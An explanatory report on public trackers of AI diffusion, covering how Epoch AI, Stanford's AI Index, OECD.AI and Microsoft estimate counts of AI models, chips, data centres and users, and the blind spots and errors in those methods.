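# Public Trackers of AI Diffusion and Their Blind Spots

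## What AI trackers are and how they get their numbers

An AI tracker is a regularly updated public dataset, index or dashboard that measures the development or use of artificial intelligence. Some trackers count AI models, while others count the chips that run the models, the people and companies that use them, or the laws that governments pass about them. Officials want these figures so they can compare their countries with others, a need that Japanese vice-minister Makiko Yamada described in *OECD.AI Policy Observatory launch brings experts together*. Nobody has a complete register of the world's models, chips or users, so the people who run trackers compile their totals from partial evidence. Each method has blind spots, which are relevant things that it cannot detect or does not count.

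### Three senses of diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of a technology. For AI, the word covers at least three things: who can build strong models, who has the hardware, and who uses AI, regardless of who built it or where it runs. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* makes the same division, into frontier builders, infrastructure builders and users, and the company's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) introduces a separate index for each.

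The United States leads in AI models and hardware but ranks much lower in use. It produced 50 notable models (those that pass certain tests of importance) in 2025, against China's 30, and has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to the research chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* ranked it 24th, with 28.3% of working-age Americans using generative AI in the second half of 2025. By the first quarter of 2026 it had risen to 21st, with 31.3%, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1%, although it was not among the seven countries that Microsoft had found to have produced the world's top 200 models.

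Even within one sense of the word, the choice of unit can change the ranking. China has fewer data centres (449) than Germany (529) or the United Kingdom (523), but Microsoft estimates that China and the United States together hold 86% of the world's data-centre capacity. A count of buildings gives a small server hall the same weight as a giant campus, as Stanford HAI notes beside its own country list.

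### The organisations behind the figures

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that began work in 2021. Its databases cover more than 3,200 machine-learning models going back to 1950, over 500 large computing clusters, chip sales and ownership, and data centres that its staff track through satellite images and permits. It updates the databases continuously and refreshes the downloadable table described in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) every day. When it opened its data hub, Epoch AI said policymakers and journalists were among those already relying on the data.

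Most of Epoch AI's listed funding comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its grants listed in Epoch AI's *Funders* total about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million from October 2026. The same page lists work with the EU's AI Office and with companies whose activity Epoch AI measures, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It also discloses investments in AI and semiconductor stocks. Epoch AI treats editorial independence as a criterion when choosing partners. None of this shows that a figure is wrong, but it is a reason to value outsiders' ability to download the data and check the methods.

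Stanford's AI Index is an annual book-length report for policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has produced it since 2017, and the idea came out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (Lynch, *Inside the AI Index*, 2026). The ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), appeared in April 2026. Much of it compiles other organisations' data, and the editors thank Epoch AI, GitHub, LinkedIn, McKinsey and three others for providing it. Business Data Solutions' summary of the edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), names Google, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, the US National Science Foundation, Quid and Infosys as supporting partners. People with posts at Anthropic, Google and Salesforce sit on the steering committee. Stanford HAI calls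 the index independent, but concedes that organisations with a stake in the technology's success produce much of the data in the field.

The third project is the AI Policy Observatory, OECD.AI, which the OECD launched in February 2020. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation funded by its members, which are mostly rich countries. The site is meant to help countries apply the OECD AI Principles, an intergovernmental standard, and *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists its readers as policymakers, researchers, businesses and civil society. It has live dashboards on investment and research, records of national policies and a monitor of AI incidents. It also publishes official statistics, which are updated more slowly. *OECD.AI Policy Observatory launch brings experts together* reports that Michael Schoenstein, a German official, warned at the launch that without a shared understanding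 of what AI is, "we don't know what we are measuring". According to the OECD's *Trends & data overview*, an agreed way of quantifying AI is still a goal.

### FLOP and H100-equivalents

"Compute" can mean either the computing capacity of AI chips or the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. The two are measured in different units.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Researchers measure a model's training compute in total FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

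Capacity is a matter of speed, and chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them all into one common chip, Nvidia's H100. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing capacity of a single H100. To add up a mixed stock, one multiplies the number of chips of each type by their speed relative to an H100. In this example the older and newer chips are invented:

| Chip | Number | Speed relative to an H100 | H100e |
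|---|---|---|---|
| Older chip | 30,000 | 0.3 | 9,000 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Newer chip | 8,000 | 2.5 | 20,000 |
| Total | 48,000 | | 39,000 |

The older chips make up more than 60% of the stock but supply less than a quarter of its capacity. A reader would therefore learn little about capacity from a headline about "48,000 AI chips".

The two units are related through running time. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If the chips run at 40% of that speed, the stock in the table would need about a year to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations of Grok 4's training. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, which Epoch AI rates at roughly 700,000 H100e, would need about three weeks.

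The total depends on the numerical precision at which the chips are compared, but doesn't show which precision was used. Chips run faster when they handle numbers with fewer digits, and some gain more from this than others. If the older chip had a relative speed of 0.3 in 16-bit work but only 0.15 in 8-bit work, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit would lower the total from 39,000 to 34,500 H100e for the same chips. The unit also leaves out memory and the network between chips, both of which affect what a cluster can do.

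### Four methods and their typical errors

The simplest way to get a number is to list documented items. Epoch AI's model database does this, with rules about what to include, and its typical error is omission. Stanford HAI warns that the list is "not a census". Its coverage, the share of the real total that it contains, is hard to know. The 2026 edition of Stanford HAI's report has 95 notable models for 2025 and, elsewhere in the same chapter, 5.6 million AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Most of those projects would not belong on a list of important models, but the gap gives an idea of how selective the list is. The entries themselves are also missing data, and not at random. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) for several of their largest systems. As a result, reported parameter counts have stayed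 near one trillion for three years, which Stanford HAI thinks understates the real growth.

When developers publish nothing, analysts have to estimate. Epoch AI's researchers estimate training compute from the hardware and how it was used, or by counting the operations that a model of known design needs for a known amount of data. If neither is possible, they compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute they know. One wrong assumption shifts every figure built on it. For example, Stanford HAI reports an estimate of 29.6 gigawatts for the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025, about the peak demand of New York state. The chips account for 11.8 gigawatts, and the estimate multiplies that by about 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and other equipment. With a multiplier of 2, the total would be 23.6 gigawatts, and the comparison with New York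 would no longer hold.

Some trackers avoid this kind of guesswork by surveying people or firms directly. Epoch AI publishes polling on AI use, and statistical offices survey businesses. The usual problem with surveys is how they define use. "Have you ever used AI?" and "Did you use AI at work last week?" will produce very different percentages from the same people, and readers seldom see the question behind a headline figure. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached 53% "population adoption" within three years and, in the same paragraph, gives the US usage rate as 28.3%. In the ranking that supplied the US rate, only the United Arab Emirates and Singapore were above 53%, so the two figures must either use different definitions of a user or describe different populations.

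Usage logs have an advantage over surveys because they record what people do. Microsoft bases its country figures on telemetry, the usage data that software sends automatically to its maker, and adjusts them for differences in devices, internet access and population. But a company's customers may not resemble everyone else. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) repeats a warning that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft finds the strongest adoption of DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot, in places that include these, so its estimates are weakest where people are likely to have different habits.

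Data arrive late under all four methods, and the delay can look like a trend. The 2026 AI Index lists 98 notable models for 2024 and 95 for 2025, which Stanford HAI describes as a decline. But Epoch AI keeps adding older models to the database as its staff find them, so the latest year's count is the most likely to grow, and a few late entries would erase the drop of three. Similarly, estimated world chip capacity rose by 3.9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025 but by only 0.5 million in the fourth, to 17.1 million. Since the estimate relies on company accounts and analysts' reports, late accounts are a likelier explanation than a sudden collapse in sales.

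### Shared sources

When several trackers publish the same number, it often comes from a single source, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Stanford's AI Index credits Epoch AI for its series on notable models, training compute and chip capacity, and the two organisations have also worked together on a report about the cost of AI development.

Other publications repeat these figures and sometimes change what they describe. Epoch AI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%, to industry alone. The AI Index's list of takeaways gives this as over 90% of "notable frontier models". But Epoch AI treats frontier models as a separate category, made up of models that were in the top ten by training compute when they were released. A Fudan University analysis, which uses the AI Index as its core reference, repeats the altered wording. The three institutions appear to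 agree, but they all rely on Epoch AI's single count, which covers notable models rather than frontier models.

Figures for AI use share a source in Microsoft's telemetry. Stanford HAI repeats the company's percentages for the United States, Singapore and the Emirates, and Our World in Data republishes the dataset. Microsoft in turn cites the AI Index for public attitudes to AI, but not for use. Repeated figures sometimes contain errors. The Emirates' rate for late 2025 is 64% in the AI Index but 54% in Lynch's article on Stanford HAI's website. For the second quarter of 2026, a Thai report on Microsoft's figures, from the news site RYT9 (2026), gives the Emirates 73.3%. A Chinese report on the same release, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives 70.1%, which is the previous quarter's figure, although its 33.0% for the United States is up to date.

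Policy records overlap by design. The European Commission and the OECD jointly built a database of national AI strategies so that their information would match. Agreement between them therefore doesn't show that either is right.

The same dependence can exist between two charts in one report. In the AI Index, world chip capacity and data-centre power rise almost together, but this does little to confirm either estimate. The power estimate is based on the rated power of the chips sold, so an error in estimated sales would distort both curves. Epoch AI's satellite and permit records of individual data centres are a better check on the sales figures because they are based on buildings rather than company revenue. This check is only partly independent, since comparing the two means converting both into H100-equivalents.

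## Counting AI models

The AI Index takes its counts of models from Epoch AI's database, so the counts depend on which models Epoch AI's staff include in the database and which of those they consider "notable".

### Entry and notability

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets loose conditions for entry. A model must have a component that learns, must have been trained, and must have reliable documentation that it exists and is relevant to machine learning. The documentation need not be a research paper. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning systems, has no paper of its own but qualifies because other sources confirm its existence. Purely theoretical work on such systems does not qualify, and neither does a model that a company trains but never mentions in public, however capable it is.

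To count as notable, a model must also pass at least one of these tests:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model trained to date, whichever is greater
- more than one million monthly active users
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark (a standard test)
- comparable historical importance
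- equal notability on other grounds, in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

Epoch AI recognises a benchmark if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a peer-reviewed paper with the benchmark as a key result. Staff can also accept other evidence, as with GraphCast, a weather model that qualified through a comparison on a weather database that is not a benchmark. Early neural networks that did worse than rival techniques but shaped later work can qualify under the historical test. Staff also have discretion to include a model that is unusually cheap for what it does.

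The cost threshold rises with spending in the industry. It stays at $1 million until some model costs more than $100 million, but if the most expensive model cost $500 million, the threshold would be $5 million. A $3 million model would then miss the threshold, although an equally expensive model had met it a few years earlier. The citation threshold has also risen, from 1,000 in an older set of rules, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, to 5,000. The questions and answers on the database's main page still give 1,000, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* doesn't list the change. Anyone comparing notable-model counts downloaded in different years should check which rule applied. Few models collect 5,000 citations within a year of release, so the newest ones mostly have to qualify in some other way.

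Epoch AI's database held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026. Its *Records* page lists 3,731, of which 1,128 (30%) are notable, but the page is undated, so the gap between the two totals doesn't measure growth. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018, with 1,801 and 536 entries respectively. Epoch AI calls its coverage of 2010 to 2018 fair but less thorough, with 131 language and 152 vision models. Only 215 models date from before 2010, and staff took them mainly from textbooks and reviews without searching systematically. Coverage of specialised fields such as audio generation is probably worse in every period. Part of the steep rise in the total therefore reflects a more thorough search for recent language and vision models.

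Epoch AI's staff try to add the most prominent new models to its database within days, but less prominent ones may take months. Epoch AI also runs an automated search through Google every week and expects major models to be in the database within two weeks of release.

Many entries are incomplete. Training compute is available for 38% of the models and the number of parameters for 64%, but training time is available for only 15% and training cost for 6%. Staff can often judge from other evidence that a model cost more than the threshold, but an outsider can look up the cost of only 225 models.

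### Estimating training compute

If a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise, its staff estimate it using one of the two methods in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. Llama 2 70B, a language model Meta released in July 2023, is open-weight, meaning that anyone with suitable hardware can download its trained parameters and run it. Meta disclosed enough about the model to estimate its training compute both ways.

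Operation counting starts from the model and its data. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

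Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and went through 2 trillion tokens once:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. For these models, the number of active parameters belongs in the formula, because the announced total would make the result far too high.

The alternative is to start from the hardware:

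training compute ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed per second × utilisation

Meta reported 1,720,320 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which have a peak speed of about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Utilisation is the share of that peak that training achieves in practice, after delays in memory and in the network between chips. Epoch AI assumed 40%:

1,720,320 × 3,600 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP

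The two results differ by about 9%, which is reassuring, though all the inputs come from Meta. A utilisation of 43.5% would make them equal. Large training runs typically achieve 30–50%, which here would give between 5.8 × 10²³ and 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Because the chip-hour method requires assuming a utilisation rate, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can. Chip-hours are also easy to misread. Meta's headline figure of 3.3 million hours covered the whole Llama 2 family, and attributing it to the 70-billion-parameter model alone would nearly double the estimate.

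When a company discloses neither set of inputs, Epoch AI's staff sometimes work from leaks or second-hand reports about the hardware, as they did for OpenAI's GPT-4. In other cases they estimate compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fit a curve relating score to compute across models whose compute is known, then use it to find the compute that would normally produce the undisclosed model's score. They check the curves by leaving out some of the results. This method overestimates compute for developers with better data or algorithms, because their models score higher with the same compute. To limit this error for leading language models from 2024, staff fitted the curves only to models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more efficient. Epoch AI also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects performance, since that would be circular.

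Each record has a confidence label. Since June 2024, each label has stood for a 90% confidence interval, a range that the estimators think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The table shows the range for each label when the estimate is 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Label | Margin either way | 90% range for an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ | Reported figures, or only utilisation assumed |
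| Likely | 10 times | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | An important detail missing, such as numerical precision |
| Speculative | 31 times | 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ | Leaks, second-hand reports, plausible ranges |

Even the "Confident" label allows a ninefold range from lowest to highest value, and "Speculative", the label given to GPT-4, allows an almost thousandfold range. The label is based on the least certain of compute, parameters and dataset size, so a record's compute figure may be more certain than its label indicates.

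Long-run trends can be reliable despite errors of this size if the errors are independent, because overestimates and underestimates then partly cancel out. Errors from one set of benchmark curves are not independent. Rankings of individual models are much more sensitive to errors, which affects the "frontier" category of models with the most training compute. Epoch AI also defines this category inconsistently, as the top ten models in the dataset overview but the top five in the description of the data fields.

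The database has 521 models that used, or may have used, at least 10²³ FLOP. As the leading models grow, models just above a fixed threshold like this fall further behind and become less likely to be notable or publicly documented. Epoch AI therefore expects its projections of the number of models above such thresholds to be too low.

### Four hard cases

When a company releases an open-weight model, thousands of people may fine-tune it by training it further on their own data. Epoch AI's policy is to prefer the version that used the most compute and to add others only if they are notable in their own right. The original will probably get an entry, as Llama 2 70B did, but nearly all the derivatives will not. The database names a base model for 709 entries, while Stanford HAI reports that uploads to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, have tripled since 2023. Epoch's approach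 is sensible for studying how AI develops, but it measures AI's spread poorly because a model with ten thousand derivatives counts the same as a model with none. The million-user test is not much help either, since nobody can see how many people run a downloaded copy.

Adding the derivatives would cause double counting when compute is summed across models, because Epoch AI includes the compute of a pretrained base model in the total for a model built on it. If a hundred small companies each fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, each version would have a total above 7 × 10²³ FLOP, and the sum of those totals would count Meta's single pretraining run a hundred times.

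A specialised biology model might be very important in its field without a million users or a costly training run. Its best chance of being classed as notable is a state-of-the-art result on a benchmark with enough citations or competitors. A new field may have no such benchmark, in which case staff decide. The wider database is easier to enter, but somebody has to find the model. Epoch AI added some models while researching AI for biology, so a jump in biology entries could mean that its researchers had started a project on the subject.

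Epoch AI's conditions don't mention language, and a Chinese technical report could be reliable documentation. But someone has to find a model documented only in Chinese, through news coverage, conferences, releases by well-known laboratories or a weekly Google search. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored companies on how much they disclose, suggests that this is difficult. A Chinese speaker on the team did an extra round of searching for Alibaba and DeepSeek, but an AI agent still found more information than the team on 16 of the 100 questions about Alibaba, while the team did better than the agent on another 16. Alibaba and DeepSeek are two of China's best-known developers, so a lesser-known one would presumably be easier to miss.

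Some products pass each request to one of several models. Epoch AI's records describe models, but the public sees a single product name, and the company may announce a single number of users. If a product has 50 million users and four models behind it, Epoch's staff could give it one entry or four. They could credit all the users to each model or try to divide them, and they could add up the training compute or record only the largest run. The published rules don't settle these choices. Other trackers have the same problem. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a note to a ranking of models explains that Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol have scores as "deployed systems with fallbacks", so the scores don't belong to a single model.

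### Notable models by country

The AI Index's country table for 2025 lists 50 notable models for the United States, 30 for China, five for South Korea, and one each for Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Stanford HAI credits a model to a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author affiliated with an institution based there, so a single model can count toward several countries' totals.

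The count shows reasonably well where the organisations behind prominent models are. The United States and China lead everyone else by too much for a few missed models to explain. Lower in the ranking, a few models could change the order. LG AI Research, a Korean company's laboratory, has four models in the tally by organisation, so South Korea's third place probably depends mostly on one firm. At most one of Google's 12 models can have been counted as British, although Google DeepMind is headquartered in London.

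The totals also depend on how companies divide their work into releases. OpenAI (19) and Google (12) together have 31 models, one more than all of China, while Anthropic has seven. A company that releases several notable versions in a year scores higher than one that releases a single stronger model. Weighting each model by its training compute would help, but Stanford HAI cautions that recent comparisons between American and Chinese compute can't be fully substantiated, because American developers haven't reported theirs. The table also doesn't measure use, so a Chinese open-weight model that runs in a hundred countries is counted only once, for China.

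Comparisons between editions can get the direction of change wrong. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's count had doubled from 15 to 30 in a year while America's grew more modestly. Stanford HAI, using the database as it stood on 12 February 2026, found that the number of new notable models had fallen in every major region. If China's count fell to 30, its 2024 total in that version of the database must have been above 30, more than twice the 15 in the news report. The 15 most likely came from an older edition, before Epoch AI's staff had added many of the Chinese models of 2024. A valid comparison must take both years from the same download, and even that slightly undercounts the later year.

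### Falling disclosure

All these estimates depend on what developers publish. The main attempt to measure how much they disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can build on. The index's third and latest edition came out in December 2025. The team asks 100 questions about each company, such as whether it discloses the compute of the final training run, and awards one point for each sufficient disclosure. Of the 100 questions, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use after release. Two people score every question independently. In 2025 they agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies can then respond, and their clarifications raised scores by almost ten points on average.

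The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. The fall partly reflects a loss of transparency among AI companies, which is how Stanford HAI presents it, but the 2024 and 2025 editions also used different sets of companies and questions.

Four of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition were new: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. Their published scores average 21.5 points, compared with about 49 for the nine companies that were also in the 2024 edition. Leaving out the newcomers removes roughly half of the fall in the average score. The top scorer of 2024, with 85 points, was absent in 2025.

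Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new questions, adapted 36 and kept only nine unchanged. They deliberately made some harder. In earlier editions a company could earn a point for a description as vague as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Because so few questions are the same, the published averages can't be used to separate the effect of stricter marking from that of greater secrecy.

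Stricter questions can't fully explain the fall in scores, however. IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, raised their scores significantly under the new criteria, and IBM's 95 is the highest in the index's history. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, far more than the others. Some of Mistral's loss may come from its decision not to submit a report, which left the researchers to look for public information themselves. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30% in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some companies also withheld information they had disclosed before, including AI21 Labs, which disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Disclosure probably did get worse, but by less than the headline fall suggests.

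The gaps that most damage model counts are in the inputs to the estimates. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in their final training run. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, which operation counting requires. Wan and colleagues add that developers are most secretive about the models that, by Epoch AI's estimates, used the most compute. The largest compute estimates in the database are therefore often the least reliable. No company published detailed statistics on how much people use its main model, so the million-user test relies on whatever figures companies choose to announce.

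Training code has become scarce too. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without it, and only four with open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. Without the code, outsiders can't easily reproduce a model or check how its developer trained it.

Releasing the weights doesn't solve this. Alibaba and DeepSeek offer their main models for download but scored only 26 and 32 on the transparency index. Stanford HAI reproduces an openness ranking of 14 models by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which only K2 Think and Olmo 3 32B Think earned any points for disclosing their pre-training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

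## Counting chips and data centres

AI hardware leaves more public traces than AI models. The companies that sell AI chips report their revenue to investors, and the buildings that house the chips are large enough to see in satellite images. Epoch AI uses these traces to estimate four quantities that readers often confuse: the chips manufacturers have sold, the chips each company owns, the chips each AI developer uses, and the capacity installed at known sites.

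The computing power a company owns can differ greatly from the computing power it uses. At the end of 2025, Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), but its laboratory Google DeepMind used only about 1.6 million. OpenAI used about 1.7 million and owned very little of it. The usage figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

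| Quantity | Main evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | Company accounts, analysts' reports | About 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 |
| Chips owned | The sales total, divided among buyers | 71% with five American companies at the end of 2025 |
| Chips used | Power disclosures, spending on cloud computing | About 6.1 million H100e for five developers at the end of 2025 |
| Capacity at known sites | Satellite images, permits, cooling equipment | 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment in late 2026 |

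### Sales, owners and users

Epoch AI bases its sales figures on chip companies' accounts and other disclosures, analysts' reports and news coverage. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists five makers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Google and Amazon install many of their chips in their own data centres, so "sold" includes chips that a company makes for itself. The H100e figures compare chips at 8-bit precision, at which an H100 performs 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

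The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a total of more than 15 million H100e when the dataset came out on 8 January 2026. By May, the estimates were about 16 million for the end of September 2025 and about 20 million for the end of December, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). These estimates imply growth of about 4 million in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 0.5 million in the AI Index, so the apparent slump in the index did come from late data.

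A chip that a manufacturer has sold may not be running yet. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it was down to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers to a company that builds servers, well before the server reaches a data centre. If the whole delay is one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, compared with about 12 million if it is two quarters. Nobody outside the industry knows the average delay, and the difference of 4 million H100e is more than twice what OpenAI was using.

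Epoch AI's staff estimate ownership by dividing the sales total among buyers, using financial reports, capital spending, analysts' estimates and their own work on data centres. They estimate that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They list whatever they can't assign to a named owner as "Other".

That method led to an error in April 2026. Staff had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", so the same chips were counted there and under Oracle's name. This made the ownership total about 1 million H100e (about 5%) too high, and every correctly counted owner's share slightly too small. Epoch AI corrected the error on 15 April, nine days after it launched the dataset. The correction brought the ownership total into line with the sales total, which the error had not affected. Comparing the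 two datasets can reveal arithmetic errors, but since one is built from the other, their agreement doesn't show that either total is right.

Chip use by AI developers is harder to estimate because most of their contracts with cloud companies are private. The best evidence concerns OpenAI, which has disclosed that the data centres it rents had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into H100e using the specifications of Nvidia's chips and assumptions about which generations OpenAI was using. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025, $16 billion, by plausible hourly prices and got a broadly similar answer. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. It includes an internal memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts.

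The resulting 90% interval for OpenAI is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. Google DeepMind's is wider, 1.01 to 2.55 million, because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and services such as recommendations. Epoch AI also estimates 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The five central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's running compute if chips spend one quarter in warehouses and on building sites between sale and use, and 51% if they spend two.

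The definition of a developer's chip use is also debatable. When a business uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, the models run on Microsoft's chips, which Epoch AI leaves out of OpenAI's total. Epoch AI estimates that including them might raise the total by about 25%, and by 50% at most.

### From cooling towers to chips

The fourth dataset starts from buildings, which Epoch AI's staff find through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. They occasionally find sites by chance, as when they were looking for part of a Meta site and came across data centres belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. In satellite images, an AI data centre looks different from a warehouse because it has large cooling units outside, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling units are the most useful of these features because nearly all the electricity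 that chips use turns into heat.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example from Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, where one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's staff used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how the size and number of fans relate to the heat a unit can remove. This relationship implies a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW) for the Omaha building. A permit for the building states a capacity of 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

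The next step is to find the power of the computing equipment itself, called IT power:

IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. It must be more than 1 but less than the ratio of the site's total power to its IT power, which Epoch AI normally assumes is 1.2 for Google. The Omaha building should therefore have between 175 and 210 MW of IT power, or about 190 MW.

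Power then has to be converted into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads)

The overheads cover the rest of the server and the network. For servers other than Nvidia's, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74, which it takes from an Nvidia system. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed relative to an H100 gives the site's H100e.

Owners seldom disclose which chips are in a building, so staff infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. A wrong inference can make the estimate of computing capacity much too high or too low. By Epoch AI's latest figures, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's own chips, has about 790 H100e per megawatt of IT power, while OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1,240. 190 MW of IT power would support about 150,000 H100e at the New Carlisle rate and 235,000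 at the Abilene rate.

The power estimate is also uncertain. Based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be double or half the model's figure. In practice, Epoch AI found that its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it learned the real cooling capacity, and between 77% and 118% of the reference value in others. It thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which for Omaha would mean 136 to 266 MW. Combined with the two rates above, the same seven cooling towers could correspond to about 110,000 to 330,000 H100e. The error could be larger for a new site, because staff adjusted the cooling model after comparing it with the same reference values.

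Some errors come from misreading images. Staff at first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, so the cooling model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

Epoch AI therefore looks for several kinds of evidence about each site. For one building at Abilene, it had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Permits often state the number and size of backup generators, though builders can change their plans and some sites have far less backup than they need to run at full power.

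Satellite images can also be used to check company announcements. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, compares images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the builder's press releases. In April 2025 the builder announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month shows parts of the site without foundations. The paper also suggests that images give only a rough measure of capacity. It reports that Epoch AI's method gives a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW for xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis, which has a published capacity of 300 MW. Its author, who had worked on Epoch AI's project, concludes that images are better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, where little changes on the outside.

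### Coverage and the missing compute

Epoch AI's site database listed 13 data centres, all in the United States, when it opened in November 2025. They held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e that manufacturers had delivered, a share that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) rounds to 15%. In September 2026 the database listed 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By 3 December the estimate was 46%.

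Better searching explains only part of this rise. The largest sites have also grown, and the top five now hold about 4.9 million H100e, almost twice as much as all 13 sites did a year earlier. The definition of coverage also seems to have changed. The first figure was a share of chips delivered, while Epoch AI describes the latest one as a share of chips deployed, which is a smaller total. At the end of 2025, this switch would have raised the coverage of any list by a quarter, assuming chips are deployed three months after delivery.

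The 46% estimate has a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, so the rise from 44% to 46% is much too small to be meaningful on its own. But the rise since 2025 is too large to be estimation error.

Epoch AI's older database of GPU clusters (a GPU is the kind of chip that Nvidia makes for AI) has more than 500 entries but appears to cover much less of the world's compute than the list of 99 data centres. The website Tech Jack Solutions puts the clusters database's coverage at 10–20% of global performance and credits the figure to Epoch AI. The database relies mainly on announcements and news reports, and the biggest sites account for so much of the world's compute that a shorter list can cover more of it. Adding the two together would count some sites twice, including Abilene.

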